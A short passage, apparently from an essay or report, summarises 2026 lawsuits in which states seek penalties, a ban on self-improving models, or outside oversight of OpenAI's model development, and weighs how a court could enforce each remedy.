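Other plaintiffs have asked for less sweeping orders. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October over harm to users. They want financial penalties and a ban on self-improving models unless the company can ensure that those models share human values. Florida has asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request was still pending in mid-November. Florida's proposed order seems the easiest to carry out, because a court can check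 whether an overseer exists, but there is no agreed test for whether a model shares human values.
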